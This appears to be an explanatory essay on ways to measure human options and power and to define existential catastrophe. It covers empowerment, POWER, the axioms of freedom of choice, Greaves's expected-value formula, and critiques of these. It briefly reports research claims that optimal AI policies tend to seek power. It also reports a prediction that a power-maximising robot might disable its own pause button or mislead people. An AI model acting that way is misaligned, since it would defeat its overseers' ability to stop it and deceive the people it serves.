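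Applying the definition requires a way to measure how many options people have. AI researchers have proposed several measures, and economists worked on much the same problem before them.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of it as "how much control or influence" an agent has, where an agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a robot. They borrowed the mathematics of communication channels. The agent's action is the message sent, a later state of the world is the message received, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel between them:

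empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action or series of actions, S is the state that follows, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information an observer gains about A by seeing S. The maximum is over all ways p(a) of assigning probabilities to the possible actions.

If four buttons each turn on a different light, an observer can tell from the light which button the agent pressed, so empowerment is 2 bits. If all four turn on the same light, empowerment is zero. Unreliable controls also lower it. Two buttons that always turn on their own lights give 1 bit, but if each turns on the other's light 10 percent of the time, they give 0.53 bits. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

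Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that the measure concerns potential influence, so a person who could press any of the four buttons has 2 bits even if she never presses one. The measure is therefore relevant to comfortable dependence, where people may not want to change anything but it matters whether they could.

The formula contains no goals, which makes it look neutral but also means that useless options count in full. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot assistant can either let her pursue her goal or give her a board of seven switches that affect none of the four goals.

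With the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or none at each of the three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Without it, she can reach any of the four goals at any step, or never reach one, so there are 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the board, and she would never get what she wanted. By the same measure, humanity might seem better off if it lost the ability to choose its governments but gained a billion ways to customise a video game.

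The example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every result was a goal someone might have, so there were no useless switches. They ranked the 50 states in each environment twice, once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with people's ability to reach their goals. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

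### POWER

Alexander Turner and colleagues wanted to show why AI systems with very different goals might all seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), they defined a measure, written POWER in capitals, that includes goals without favouring a particular one. It starts from a probability distribution over goals, works out how well a perfect planner could do at each goal from its present state, and averages the results:

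POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

R is a goal, expressed as a reward for each state of the world. V(s) is the total reward a perfect planner with that goal could expect starting from state s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the planner can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

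Suppose an agent can choose one of several final states and stay there, and the worth of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With k states to choose from, the best is worth k/(k + 1) on average. One option gives 0.50, two give 0.67 and nine give 0.90, so each extra option adds less than the one before. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, keeping options open tends to increase POWER and tends to be the best policy for most goals.

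The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a similar idea in 1995. As Foster (2010) describes it in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Arrow suggested assigning a probability to each set of preferences a person might turn out to have, and averaging the value of the best available option under each. Foster's example is a graduate who is unsure whether she would rather be a teacher or a civil engineer. If she were certain to prefer engineering, the chance to teach would add nothing, but since she may change her mind, it has some value as insurance.

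Both measures need a distribution over goals, and choosing one involves a value judgement because no fact about the world determines which distribution is right for defining a catastrophe. If all conceivable goals are equally likely, a wish to stack the Earth's rocks into cubes counts as much as a wish to raise children. If the distribution reflects the goals people have today, the measures give little weight to options that only later generations would want.

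### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

POWER also assumes a perfect planner, whereas people make mistakes, lack information and get in each other's way. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that allows for all of this. Heitzig and Potham designed it as a goal for AI systems, which would try to increase people's power instead of guessing what people want. They say openly that they chose its parameters to give the AI the incentives they consider desirable.

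For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then

W = log₂ X, where X is the sum over all goals of V(g)^ζ

If someone can reach any of k goals with certainty, X is k, so X is roughly the effective number of goals within reach. The parameter ζ (zeta) sets the attitude to risk. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, and each of the four possible results has a different prize. The person can then reach each of four goals with probability one half. If ζ is 1, X is 2 and the person has 1 bit of power, the same as someone who can choose between two certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham prefer a ζ of 2, which reduces X to 1 and the person's power to zero, because they want the AI to make people's choices reliable, but someone who likes taking risks might prefer a ζ of 1.

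A second parameter, ξ (xi), determines how much inequality matters. Each person contributes −1/X^ξ to the total, and Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1. Reducing someone from two options to one then lowers the total by 0.5. Giving a billion more options to another person who already has two can't offset this loss, because that person's contribution can only rise from −0.5 towards zero. Heitzig and Potham therefore say this setting discourages the AI from taking away a person's last binary choice.

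However, this protection works only against a single beneficiary. If two other people each go from two options to 1,000, their gains add up to nearly 1 and outweigh the loss. With ξ at 10, outweighing the loss would take at least 1,024 such beneficiaries. Someone who thinks no number of gains to others can justify taking away a person's last choice would reject every finite value of ξ.

The measure also discounts the future. In their experiment, Heitzig and Potham multiplied the weight of power by 0.99 at each step. If a step were a year, power 500 years from now would count for less than 1 percent as much as power today, so the measure would give nearly the same score to a dictatorship that lasts five centuries and one that lasts forever. Discounting might be reasonable for training an assistant, but it would be strange in a definition meant to cover permanent losses.

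In the experiment's small simulated world, a locked door separated a person from most of the places they might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also predict behaviour that people may not welcome. For example, a robot that considered itself very helpful might disable its own pause button, or mislead people about each other's behaviour if that made it easier for them to reach their goals.

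The measure adds up individuals' power with a penalty for inequality, so it would show an enormous loss under a lasting dictatorship. If we instead measured the empowerment of humanity as a single agent, the loss might be small, since the dictator could still steer the world in many directions. For comfortable dependence, the result varies with the proportion of listed goals that are private rather than about society as a whole.

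Extinction raises a different problem. The formula uses a fixed list of people, each of whom contributes a negative number. If the list changed with births and deaths, a smaller population would tend to score higher, and an empty world would score best. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, could cause difficulties in very large settings. Anyone who used the measure to judge the peaceful succession would have to resolve both issues.

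### Three axioms that lead to counting

Given how many choices these measures require, simply counting options might seem more neutral. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, found a surprisingly strong argument for doing so. They proposed three axioms for comparing menus, or sets of options, by how much freedom of choice each offers:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
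2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees explains the first axiom by noting that a person with only one option has no real choice, whatever the option is. Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts all three axioms must rank menus by the number of options on them.

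The proof starts from the first axiom, which implies that a menu with only tea offers as much freedom as one with only coffee. If we add juice to both, the third axiom implies that tea and juice offer as much freedom as coffee and juice. Swapping one option for another therefore makes no difference. The second axiom implies that tea and juice offer more freedom than tea alone. If we add coffee to both menus, the third axiom implies that three drinks offer more freedom than two. Repeating these steps extends both results to menus of any size, so only the number of options matters.

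Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive and give an example of its flaw. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one, though each menu has two options. The problem comes from the third axiom. A train alone and a red car alone both offer no choice, but adding a blue car creates a real choice with the train and a trivial one with the red car. Economists such as Klemisch-Ahlert, in *Freedom of choice* (1993), have compared counting with other rankings, but it has proved difficult to build a good measure of variety from judgements about how similar two options are.

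The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores what people want. In 1990 he wrote that it is "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences over the alternatives". A choice of three prisons seems to offer less freedom than a choice of three universities. But if we count only the options that people have reason to want, those who disagree about what is worth wanting will also disagree about how much freedom an event has destroyed.

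### Albania's traffic lights

Charles Taylor's 1979 essay *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* makes the best-known case against measuring freedom by counting lost options. Taylor, a philosopher, compared Britain, which allowed religion, with communist Albania, which had banned it but had few traffic lights. A London driver who stops at ten red lights a day does so 3,650 times a year, while a weekly churchgoer attends 52 services. If freedom depends on how many acts the authorities prevent, Albania might come out as the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd because religion matters to people far more than driving without interruption. On his view, we can't compare freedoms without judging which purposes are significant.

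One reply is that the comparison undercounts the options a religious ban removes. A red light delays a driver for a minute, but she can still go anywhere she likes. Under a ban enforced by prison, a believer who prays in public loses nearly everything she could have done over the next ten years. To capture this loss, the political philosopher Ian Carter would measure freedom by the combinations of actions a person could perform without being prevented, allowing for how likely prevention is, as he told Costella (2021) in *Grounding Equal Freedom*. "Pray in public, then go home and raise a family" would be such a combination in Britain but not in Albania.

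Carter also has a deeper reason for leaving values out of the measure. He thinks freedom has "non-specific value", meaning that more of it is good apart from the value of any particular thing one is free to do. For example, people may be wrong about what is worthwhile, and may discover better ways to live if they have room to experiment. If we counted only the options already known to be valuable, we could list them and would not need to talk about an amount of freedom.

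Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, makes a similar point with apples. One person may have more apples while another has better ones, and calling the better apples "more" confuses quantity with quality. So Taylor's example might show that Britain's freedoms were better than Albania's, but not that there were more of them. However, a definition of catastrophe has to specify whether the number of freedoms or their quality matters. If a government legalised a thousand new traffic manoeuvres and banned religion, the increase in the number of freedoms would not comfort people who care about faith.

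### What it means for a measure to be neutral

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that even a pure count of options is neutral. To count options, we have to decide where one ends and the next begins, and Sugden argues that that decision rests on assumptions about what people might reasonably want to choose. Carter's approach measures how much a person could physically change the world, chiefly by moving things. Sugden asks why a physicist's perspective should take priority over a biologist's or an artist's.

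In reply, Carter distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral to the extent that it doesn't imply that one ethical position is better than its rivals. It is value-independent if one can justify the definition without appealing to ethics. Carter says a measure of freedom should be value-free, but accepts that there may be ethical reasons for choosing it.

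This is a good defence of the wording, but people can still dispute the choice of measure. Carter's reasons for measuring freedom come from a liberal tradition that values experiment and individual choice. Someone who believes that God has revealed how everyone should live could count the options correctly and still see no point in counting them, because they might think a world with only that way of life had lost nothing of value.

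The physical measure has another weakness, which Garnett illustrates with wine lists. A restaurant that offers fifty varieties of wine has a more varied list than one that offers fifty bottles of merlot, but drinking a Chianti has much the same physical effects as drinking a merlot. Similarly, an elected council and an AI system might build the same roads and hospitals. A measure based on moving matter would then hardly distinguish between them, even though many people fear losing elected government.

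Garnett's own solution combines quantity, variety and the value of particular options. He accepts that judgements about variety depend on human interests, but thinks they are often less controversial than judgements about what is good. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. This is the most promising way to count options with limited moral agreement, provided that people who disagree about values sort the options into the same groups.

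### Five futures

They may not do so when the options are whole futures. Suppose humanity can reach five futures. AI systems run three of them, which differ only in the style of their public buildings. People govern themselves in the other two, through a world parliament in one and in thousands of independent towns in the other. An event then makes both self-governed futures impossible but makes four more AI-run futures possible, each with a new style of architecture.

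| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| number of futures | 5 | 7 |
| base-2 logarithm of that number | 2.32 bits | 2.81 bits |
| average best, if each future has its own worth | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| average best, if near-identical futures share one worth | 0.75 | 0.50 |

By a simple count, the event gave humanity more options, and the logarithm in the second row also rises. If people can reach each future with certainty, this logarithm is humanity's empowerment. It is then also humanity's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure, if humanity is treated as one person.

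The last two rows follow the approach behind POWER. Somebody who doesn't know which futures are good assigns each one a random worth, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and calculates the average worth of the best one. If the draws are independent, this average rises from 5/6 to 7/8 after the event. But a different style of building would hardly turn a bad future into a good one. If the AI-run futures therefore share a single draw, there are effectively three different futures before the event and one after it, so the average falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

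Whether humanity gained or lost therefore depends on which futures count as alike, and grouping them by who governs is contestable. If people would be equally healthy and happy in all five original futures and all four new ones, someone who cares only about how well people live would value every future equally. The average would then be 0.50 both before and after the event.

Whether the event meets the definition's threshold of "most" also depends on how the futures are grouped. The event closed off two of the five original futures, which is only 40 percent. But if the three AI-run futures count as one, it closed off two of three, which is most of them.

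### Losses that show up on any weighting

One test avoids these disputes. If an event removes some of people's options and adds none, then options were lost, whatever weight each one carries. If the event in the example had removed the two self-governed futures and added nothing, the count would have fallen from 5 to 3, the logarithm from 2.32 to 1.58 bits, and the average best from 0.83 to 0.75 with independent draws or from 0.75 to 0.50 with a shared draw. More generally, removing options without adding any can't increase their total weight, provided no weight is negative, and can't improve the best available option.

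Economists call this comparison set inclusion. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) find no objection to the claim that a menu offers at least as much freedom as any menu it contains. But they consider it extremely strong to add, as Sen did in one of his proofs, that one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains the other.

Losing options can increase a person's power if we measure what people can achieve instead of what is open to them. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, a long menu can reduce a person's power because it makes mistakes more likely. With ζ at 2 and one particular setting for how error-prone the person is, power is highest with about 19 options. Cutting a menu from 40 options to 19 would then increase the person's power, even though it removes 21 options.

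The test also doesn't measure how bad a loss is. If a treaty destroyed the last stocks of a deadly virus and opened up nothing new, it would remove options, but hardly anyone would miss them. The test can't show whether people have lost most of their options or only a few, either, because that requires a way of weighing options.

The greatest limitation of set inclusion is that it rarely applies. Foster describes it as severely incomplete, since it can't compare two menus when each has something the other lacks. It works for human extinction, after which humans have no options. But if the subjects of a lasting dictatorship get one new vaccine, they gain an option they didn't have before, and the test gives no result. The same is true of comfortable dependence, which would probably bring many new medicines and entertainments.

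The test gives no result for the five futures either, because the four new AI-run futures were not available before. It would show a loss if we dismissed those four as trivial variations on the original three, but we would first have to judge that the style of public buildings is trivial and that self-government isn't.

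## Loss of humanity's long-term potential

Simply counting options gives a new style of public building the same weight as self-government, so philosophers who study the worst disasters usually weigh futures by their value. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, the best known, describes an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves explains that Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it would obviously destroy that potential.

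"Desirable" is openly evaluative, and Bostrom doesn't specify who has to desire the development. Ord leaves the word out, but "potential" is evaluative too. Humanity can torture every animal on Earth, and nobody would call losing that ability a loss of potential.

Both definitions compare the future with what it could have been, so a catastrophe doesn't have to make anything worse than it is now. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's view that locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time but may lose a great deal later. He also describes "desired dystopias", such as a world permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion, though a believer might say that such a world had fulfilled humanity's potential.

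Ord deliberately doesn't specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Linch (2021) asked other forum users for a more precise definition in *How would you define "existential risk?"*, and one replied that Ord's wording contains a "pointer" to whatever moral theories we find credible. People with very different values can therefore share Ord's definition, but they can't use it to judge an outcome until they supply those values. This helps explain why the organisers of the 2023 forecasting study couldn't turn the definition into a question.

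### From potential to expected value

The simplest precise definition of "potential" is the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves rejects this definition because of a case in which a totalitarian government takes over the world and people have only a 1 percent chance of ever overthrowing it. The best future is still possible after the takeover, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential.

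Greaves also doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. Dismissing that chance as too small to matter already involves weighing futures by their probability.

Expected value weights each possible future by its probability. If the takeover leaves a 1 percent chance of escape to a future worth 100 and a 99 percent chance of a lasting dictatorship worth 5, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, about 93 percent less than the 80 before the takeover. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They add that if the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining value is lost with it. Whether most of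 it is lost depends on how bad life is under the dictatorship. If that life is worth nothing, the second event destroys all the remaining value, but if it is worth 5, the second event removes only 16 percent.

Greaves also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. On this definition, a permanent dictatorship would presumably not count as a loss of potential, because we would be assuming that the dictators do what is best and step down. But people fear such a dictatorship because they don't expect its rulers to do what is best. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value, and that "expected value" is the less confusing term.

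One could instead define an existential catastrophe by the value that an event actually destroys. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, the delay changes which children are born in the town, and a century later a descendant of one of those children sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Your help would count as an existential catastrophe because it led to an enormous loss. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd. A definition based on expected value avoids this result, because at the time refusing to help was just as likely to lead to a dictator.

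### How large the loss must be

In Greaves's definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it reduces the expected value of the future by more than a large fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would take away. In symbols:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

- V is a value function, which gives each possible future a number for how good it is.
- p is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports.
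- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future with those probabilities.
- p_C is the same set of probabilities, adjusted on the supposition that the event C happens.
- p_X is the set adjusted on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain.
- α (alpha) is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 percent but would also accept 50.

The left side is the loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The comparison with extinction is necessary because "half the value of the future" is undefined until we choose a zero point. If we added 1,000 to the value of every future, both differences would stay the same. The comparison also removes value that doesn't depend on humanity's survival, such as the happiness of distant aliens.

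The formula gives the wrong result for people who expect the future to be worse than extinction. Suppose someone values extinction at 0 and the expected future at −50, and sets α at 50 percent. The right side is then −25. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −25, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. These people need a benchmark other than extinction, as Greaves accepts.

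### News of a catastrophe

The phrase "adjusted on the supposition" involves an unstated technical choice. Greaves illustrates it with a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. The question is whether the public's finding out would be a second catastrophe.

Suppose the public's evidence supports a 20 percent chance that the regime is permanent, an outcome worth 5, and an 80 percent chance of recovery, an outcome worth 100. The expected value is 81. Then a leaked document proves that the regime is permanent.

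One way to adjust the probabilities is to condition on the leak, which means considering only the futures in which it happens. Permanence is almost certain in those futures, because the leak is strong evidence of it, so the expected value falls to about 5. That is a 94 percent loss, which makes the leak itself an existential catastrophe. This seems wrong, since the leak only reveals what the takeover had already done.

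The alternative, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging, is to suppose the leak happens but hold fixed everything it doesn't cause. A document can't make a regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 20 percent and the expected value stays at 81. In many of the futures we then consider, the document is convincing but false. Greaves prefers this method because it separates evidence of a catastrophe from the catastrophe itself.

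A commenter in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* worried that defining bad news as a catastrophe would discourage people from investigating dangers. Greaves doesn't think conditioning would distort priorities in this way, because anyone who prevents bad news also gives up the chance of good news, and before the investigation the two balance out. In the example, there is a 20 percent chance of learning that the future is worth 5 and an 80 percent chance of learning that it is worth 100, so the expected value is again 81.

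People with opposed values could agree on this part of the definition, because choosing between the two methods is a question about cause and evidence, but they would still need to agree on the probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which don't change just because somebody reads a document. But it is hard to say what makes a probability objective in human politics. Greaves cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". There may be a fact that makes such an estimate right or wrong, but Greaves thinks that depends on the level of description, from biology to social science, and finds it simpler to use the probabilities that the evidence supports.

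### One forecast, two verdicts

Disagreement about value can decide the matter even when people agree about probability. Suppose governments are about to sign a treaty that hands their main decisions to AI systems. Clara and Daniel agree that the treaty would raise the chance of humanity ending up in permanent, comfortable dependence on AI from 20 to 90 percent. If humanity avoids this dependence, people will govern themselves. Both value extinction at 0 and self-government at 100.

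Clara cares only about welfare. She expects people to live almost as well under AI rule, so she values dependence at 95. Daniel thinks running one's own affairs is a large part of a good life, so he values dependence at 20.

| | Clara | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| value of dependence | 95 | 20 |
| expected value without the treaty | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 95 = 99 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 |
| expected value with the treaty | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 95 = 95.5 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 |
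| share of expected value lost | about 4% | about 67% |

If α is 50 percent, the treaty is an existential catastrophe for Daniel but not for Clara. They accept the same formula and forecast, and differ only in the value they assign to dependence. Anyone who values it below 37.5 will agree with Daniel.

The choice of α matters too. If α is 90 percent, even Daniel wouldn't call the treaty an existential catastrophe. Someone who thought dependence was as bad as extinction wouldn't either, because the 10 percent chance of self-government would limit the loss to 87.5 percent. Ord doesn't give a precise threshold, but he says that very little of humanity's potential can remain, which suggests the threshold is high.

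The definition at least includes some outcomes that death tolls miss. A lasting dictatorship counts for almost anyone who expects its subjects to live badly, though Clara might not object much if they were content. The case of the suffering artificial minds can also count. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral argument, and that he doesn't mean to exclude animals or our successors. For someone who gives artificial minds full moral weight, the loss could exceed 100 percent, since a future full of suffering can be worse than no future. Peaceful succession could be anything from a great gain to a total loss. The attack that kills 60 people and the 20,000 scattered deaths are far too small to count, unless they change the course of history.

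### Saying whose values

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever "we" care about and want in the world, and one of them wrote in the online discussion that this is deliberately subjective. But Clara and Daniel don't want the same things. A critic in the discussion objected that, under a subjective definition, irrefutable proof that Christianity was a hoax might count as an existential catastrophe for Christians. Another participant saw no difficulty, provided everyone communicates their values correctly.

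That suggests improving the claim by naming its value function. Like Raz's Catholic expert on rabbinical law, Clara can reject Daniel's values and still agree that the treaty is an existential catastrophe by those values. Two people who agree on the facts will then agree on every such verdict.

In reply to Linch, William Kiely proposed a definition with a numerical scale of value. It assigns a billion units to the conscious experiences of the billion happiest people on Earth during 2020. Under this definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred if the world can still reach a future worth more than 10^30 units. Kiely wanted to avoid calling a wonderful future a catastrophe merely because a total utilitarian could imagine a better one. Daniel would object that the scale measures only experiences, though the definition makes that omission clear.

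A definition of this kind avoids hidden moral premises, but a government would still have to decide whose values to use. One could report the expected loss under several value functions, much as forecasters can report the chances of disasters of several sizes. If an event destroyed most of the expected value under nearly all of these functions, people would have good reason to work together to prevent it. The treaty would fail that test, because the loss would be 4 percent under one value function and 67 percent under another.

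### Replacing value words with descriptions

Clara and Daniel could instead adopt a purely descriptive definition, one without value words, such as "humans permanently lose the ability to govern themselves". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that this kind of definition might have advantages. Greaves discusses two possible advantages and doubts that either is a good enough reason to look for such a definition.

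One argument for a descriptive definition is that it might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicit value judgements. Greaves replies that researchers can keep the concept evaluative and use it to choose what to investigate. They can then study particular events in more neutral terms, for example how AI might make a regime permanent.

The second possible advantage concerns people who disagree about values. With the descriptive definition, Clara and Daniel would agree that a permanent handover to AI was an existential catastrophe, but Clara would say it hardly mattered. With an evaluative definition, they would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether this was one. Greaves sees no clear reason to think either kind of disagreement leads to a more useful discussion.

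That seems right for discussion, but the descriptive definition is better for making agreements. Two governments that promise to prevent any permanent loss of self-government each know roughly what the other has promised. A promise to prevent the loss of most expected value could mean something different to each government, and they might not find out until the event happens.

A descriptive definition still reflects the values of the person who wrote it, however. Greaves explains that people make a definition more descriptive by replacing its value words with a description they believe picks out the important real cases. Daniel would write about self-government because he thinks most of the future's value depends on it and that people might lose it. Clara would probably write about permanent poverty or misery. Each would think the other's version had strayed far from the original idea.

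The new definition will often be narrower as well. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torment. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as from extinction, so the episode is an existential catastrophe under a pure expected-value definition.

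Greaves considers the case unrealistic and thinks we might want to exclude it by requiring the loss to be permanent. That would focus attention on the dangers people worry about, and her own preferred definition includes the word "permanent". But the requirement depends on the factual belief that brief suffering on this scale won't happen. Someone who expects computers to run vast numbers of conscious minds might consider it a real danger, and the definition would then exclude one of the worst things they could imagine. Greaves acknowledges that making a definition more informative generally makes it less simple and applicable to fewer cases.

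### The charge of techno-utopianism

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the usual definitions assume a particular ethics. They call it the techno-utopian approach and identify three parts: transhumanism, which values exploring ways of living beyond the human; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which holds that for some decisions, the effects on the very distant future matter most. They doubt that many people hold even one of these views. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

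The objection is most convincing against Bostrom. His 2013 paper lists failure to reach "technological maturity" as a kind of existential catastrophe, and describes maturity as close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would put a billion years of people living sustainably and as equals, without major new technology, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find that classification absurd.

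Cremer and Kemp accept that Ord's definition and the one based on expected value are more neutral in theory, but argue that in practice people interpret both in the same techno-utopian way. In his book, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but doesn't explain why people would need farming to achieve virtue, freedom or equality. Abstract wording can make such assumptions harder to find and reject than Bostrom's explicit ones.

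Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's plan for dealing with disagreement. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with its potential. Cremer and Kemp argue that humanity can't tell which events threaten its potential until it knows what that potential is. They allow that some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, would remove many plausibly good futures. But other cases require a choice between values even while humanity is still making itself safe. For example, Bostrom has suggested that worldwide surveillance might be needed to stop people from using extremely destructive technologies, but an authoritarian state could take over the same system.

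This objection applies mainly to how people use the expected-value formula rather than to the formula itself. Someone who admires hunter-gatherers can put their own values into V and get very different results. But most readers see only the finished estimate, which is based on values chosen by the researchers who produced it.

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four parts. Two would be scientific, covering what makes global catastrophes more likely and what makes human extinction more likely. The other two would be ethical, covering whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society are good or bad. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, a mistake that the proposed division would prevent.

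The division would let people with opposed values work together on pandemics or nuclear war, although somebody would still have to decide how many deaths make a global catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. The larger drawback is that a dictatorship that killed few people would fall outside the scientific study of risk unless it made mass death more likely. Cremer and Kemp suggest that ethicists start by identifying dystopias that most theories of value reject, which should be easier than agreeing on an ideal. A lasting dictatorship would be an obvious candidate.

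### Support from several moral traditions

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that concern about existential risk doesn't depend on utilitarianism. One can oppose an existential catastrophe because it would harm people alive today, or because it would deprive later generations of a future. One can also appeal to a duty to the past, since each generation inherits a civilisation that others built and has no right to throw it away. Ord adds that a civilisation that risks its own survival lacks prudence and patience, and that humans may be the only beings in the universe able to understand it. In a forum thread on *The Precipice*, one contributor makes the same defence and points out that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist.

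These arguments make a strong case for preventing extinction. The Slate Star Codex review found Ord's many reasons almost excessive, because hardly anyone wants human extinction. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons show why people with different moral theories should care about extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism.

The traditions also disagree about outcomes in which people survive. Someone who feels a duty to past generations might think that peaceful succession betrays them, while someone who cares about total well-being might welcome it. A religious conservative might think it wise to end technological progress permanently, but Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity far below its potential. People can share Ord's concern about losing humanity's potential and still disagree about which events would cause that loss.

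### Value that comes in degrees

A single threshold for catastrophe may mislead even people who agree on values. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give an example in which this rule leads to the wrong choice. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 percent less valuable forever. If a future with neither the government nor extinction is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 percent loss of value isn't an existential catastrophe.

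Bostrom's defence was that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect this:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually become nearly ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care.
- Goodness might have a ceiling so low that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. They reply that badness has no obvious floor, so bad futures could still differ enormously.
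- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other. They are undecided about this, but reply that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If those who used resources in the best way controlled a fifth of them, the future would have about a fifth of its possible value.

MacAskill had made a related argument in essays published in August 2025. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he and Fin Moorhouse argued that the best future is probably a very narrow target. Past societies lost much of their value through slavery and other practices they accepted. A future society could make an equally serious moral mistake and fall far short of what was possible, even if it survived and prospered.

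In a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the 2026 argument, one reader defended a weaker form of Bostrom's view. The reader suspects that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than 10 percent of the value humanity could otherwise have achieved, and so would be existential catastrophes anyway. If so, the threshold will seldom mislead anyone. But the reader's claim depends on what is valuable as well as on what will happen. Daniel might accept that it applies to comfortable dependence if he valued such a future slightly less, but Clara never would.

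A threshold can also miss losses that accumulate. If three treaties each removed 30 percent of the remaining expected value, together they would remove about 66 percent, although none would reach a 50 percent threshold alone. One could count the three as a single event, but that requires deciding where an event begins and ends.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest paying attention to "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This is still a threshold, but a much lower one, and it counts gains as well as losses. Clara and Daniel would both consider the AI treaty a grand challenge. Eva thinks AI systems would govern better than people and values dependence at 105, but she would also consider it one, because for her the treaty raises expected value by about 3.5 percent.

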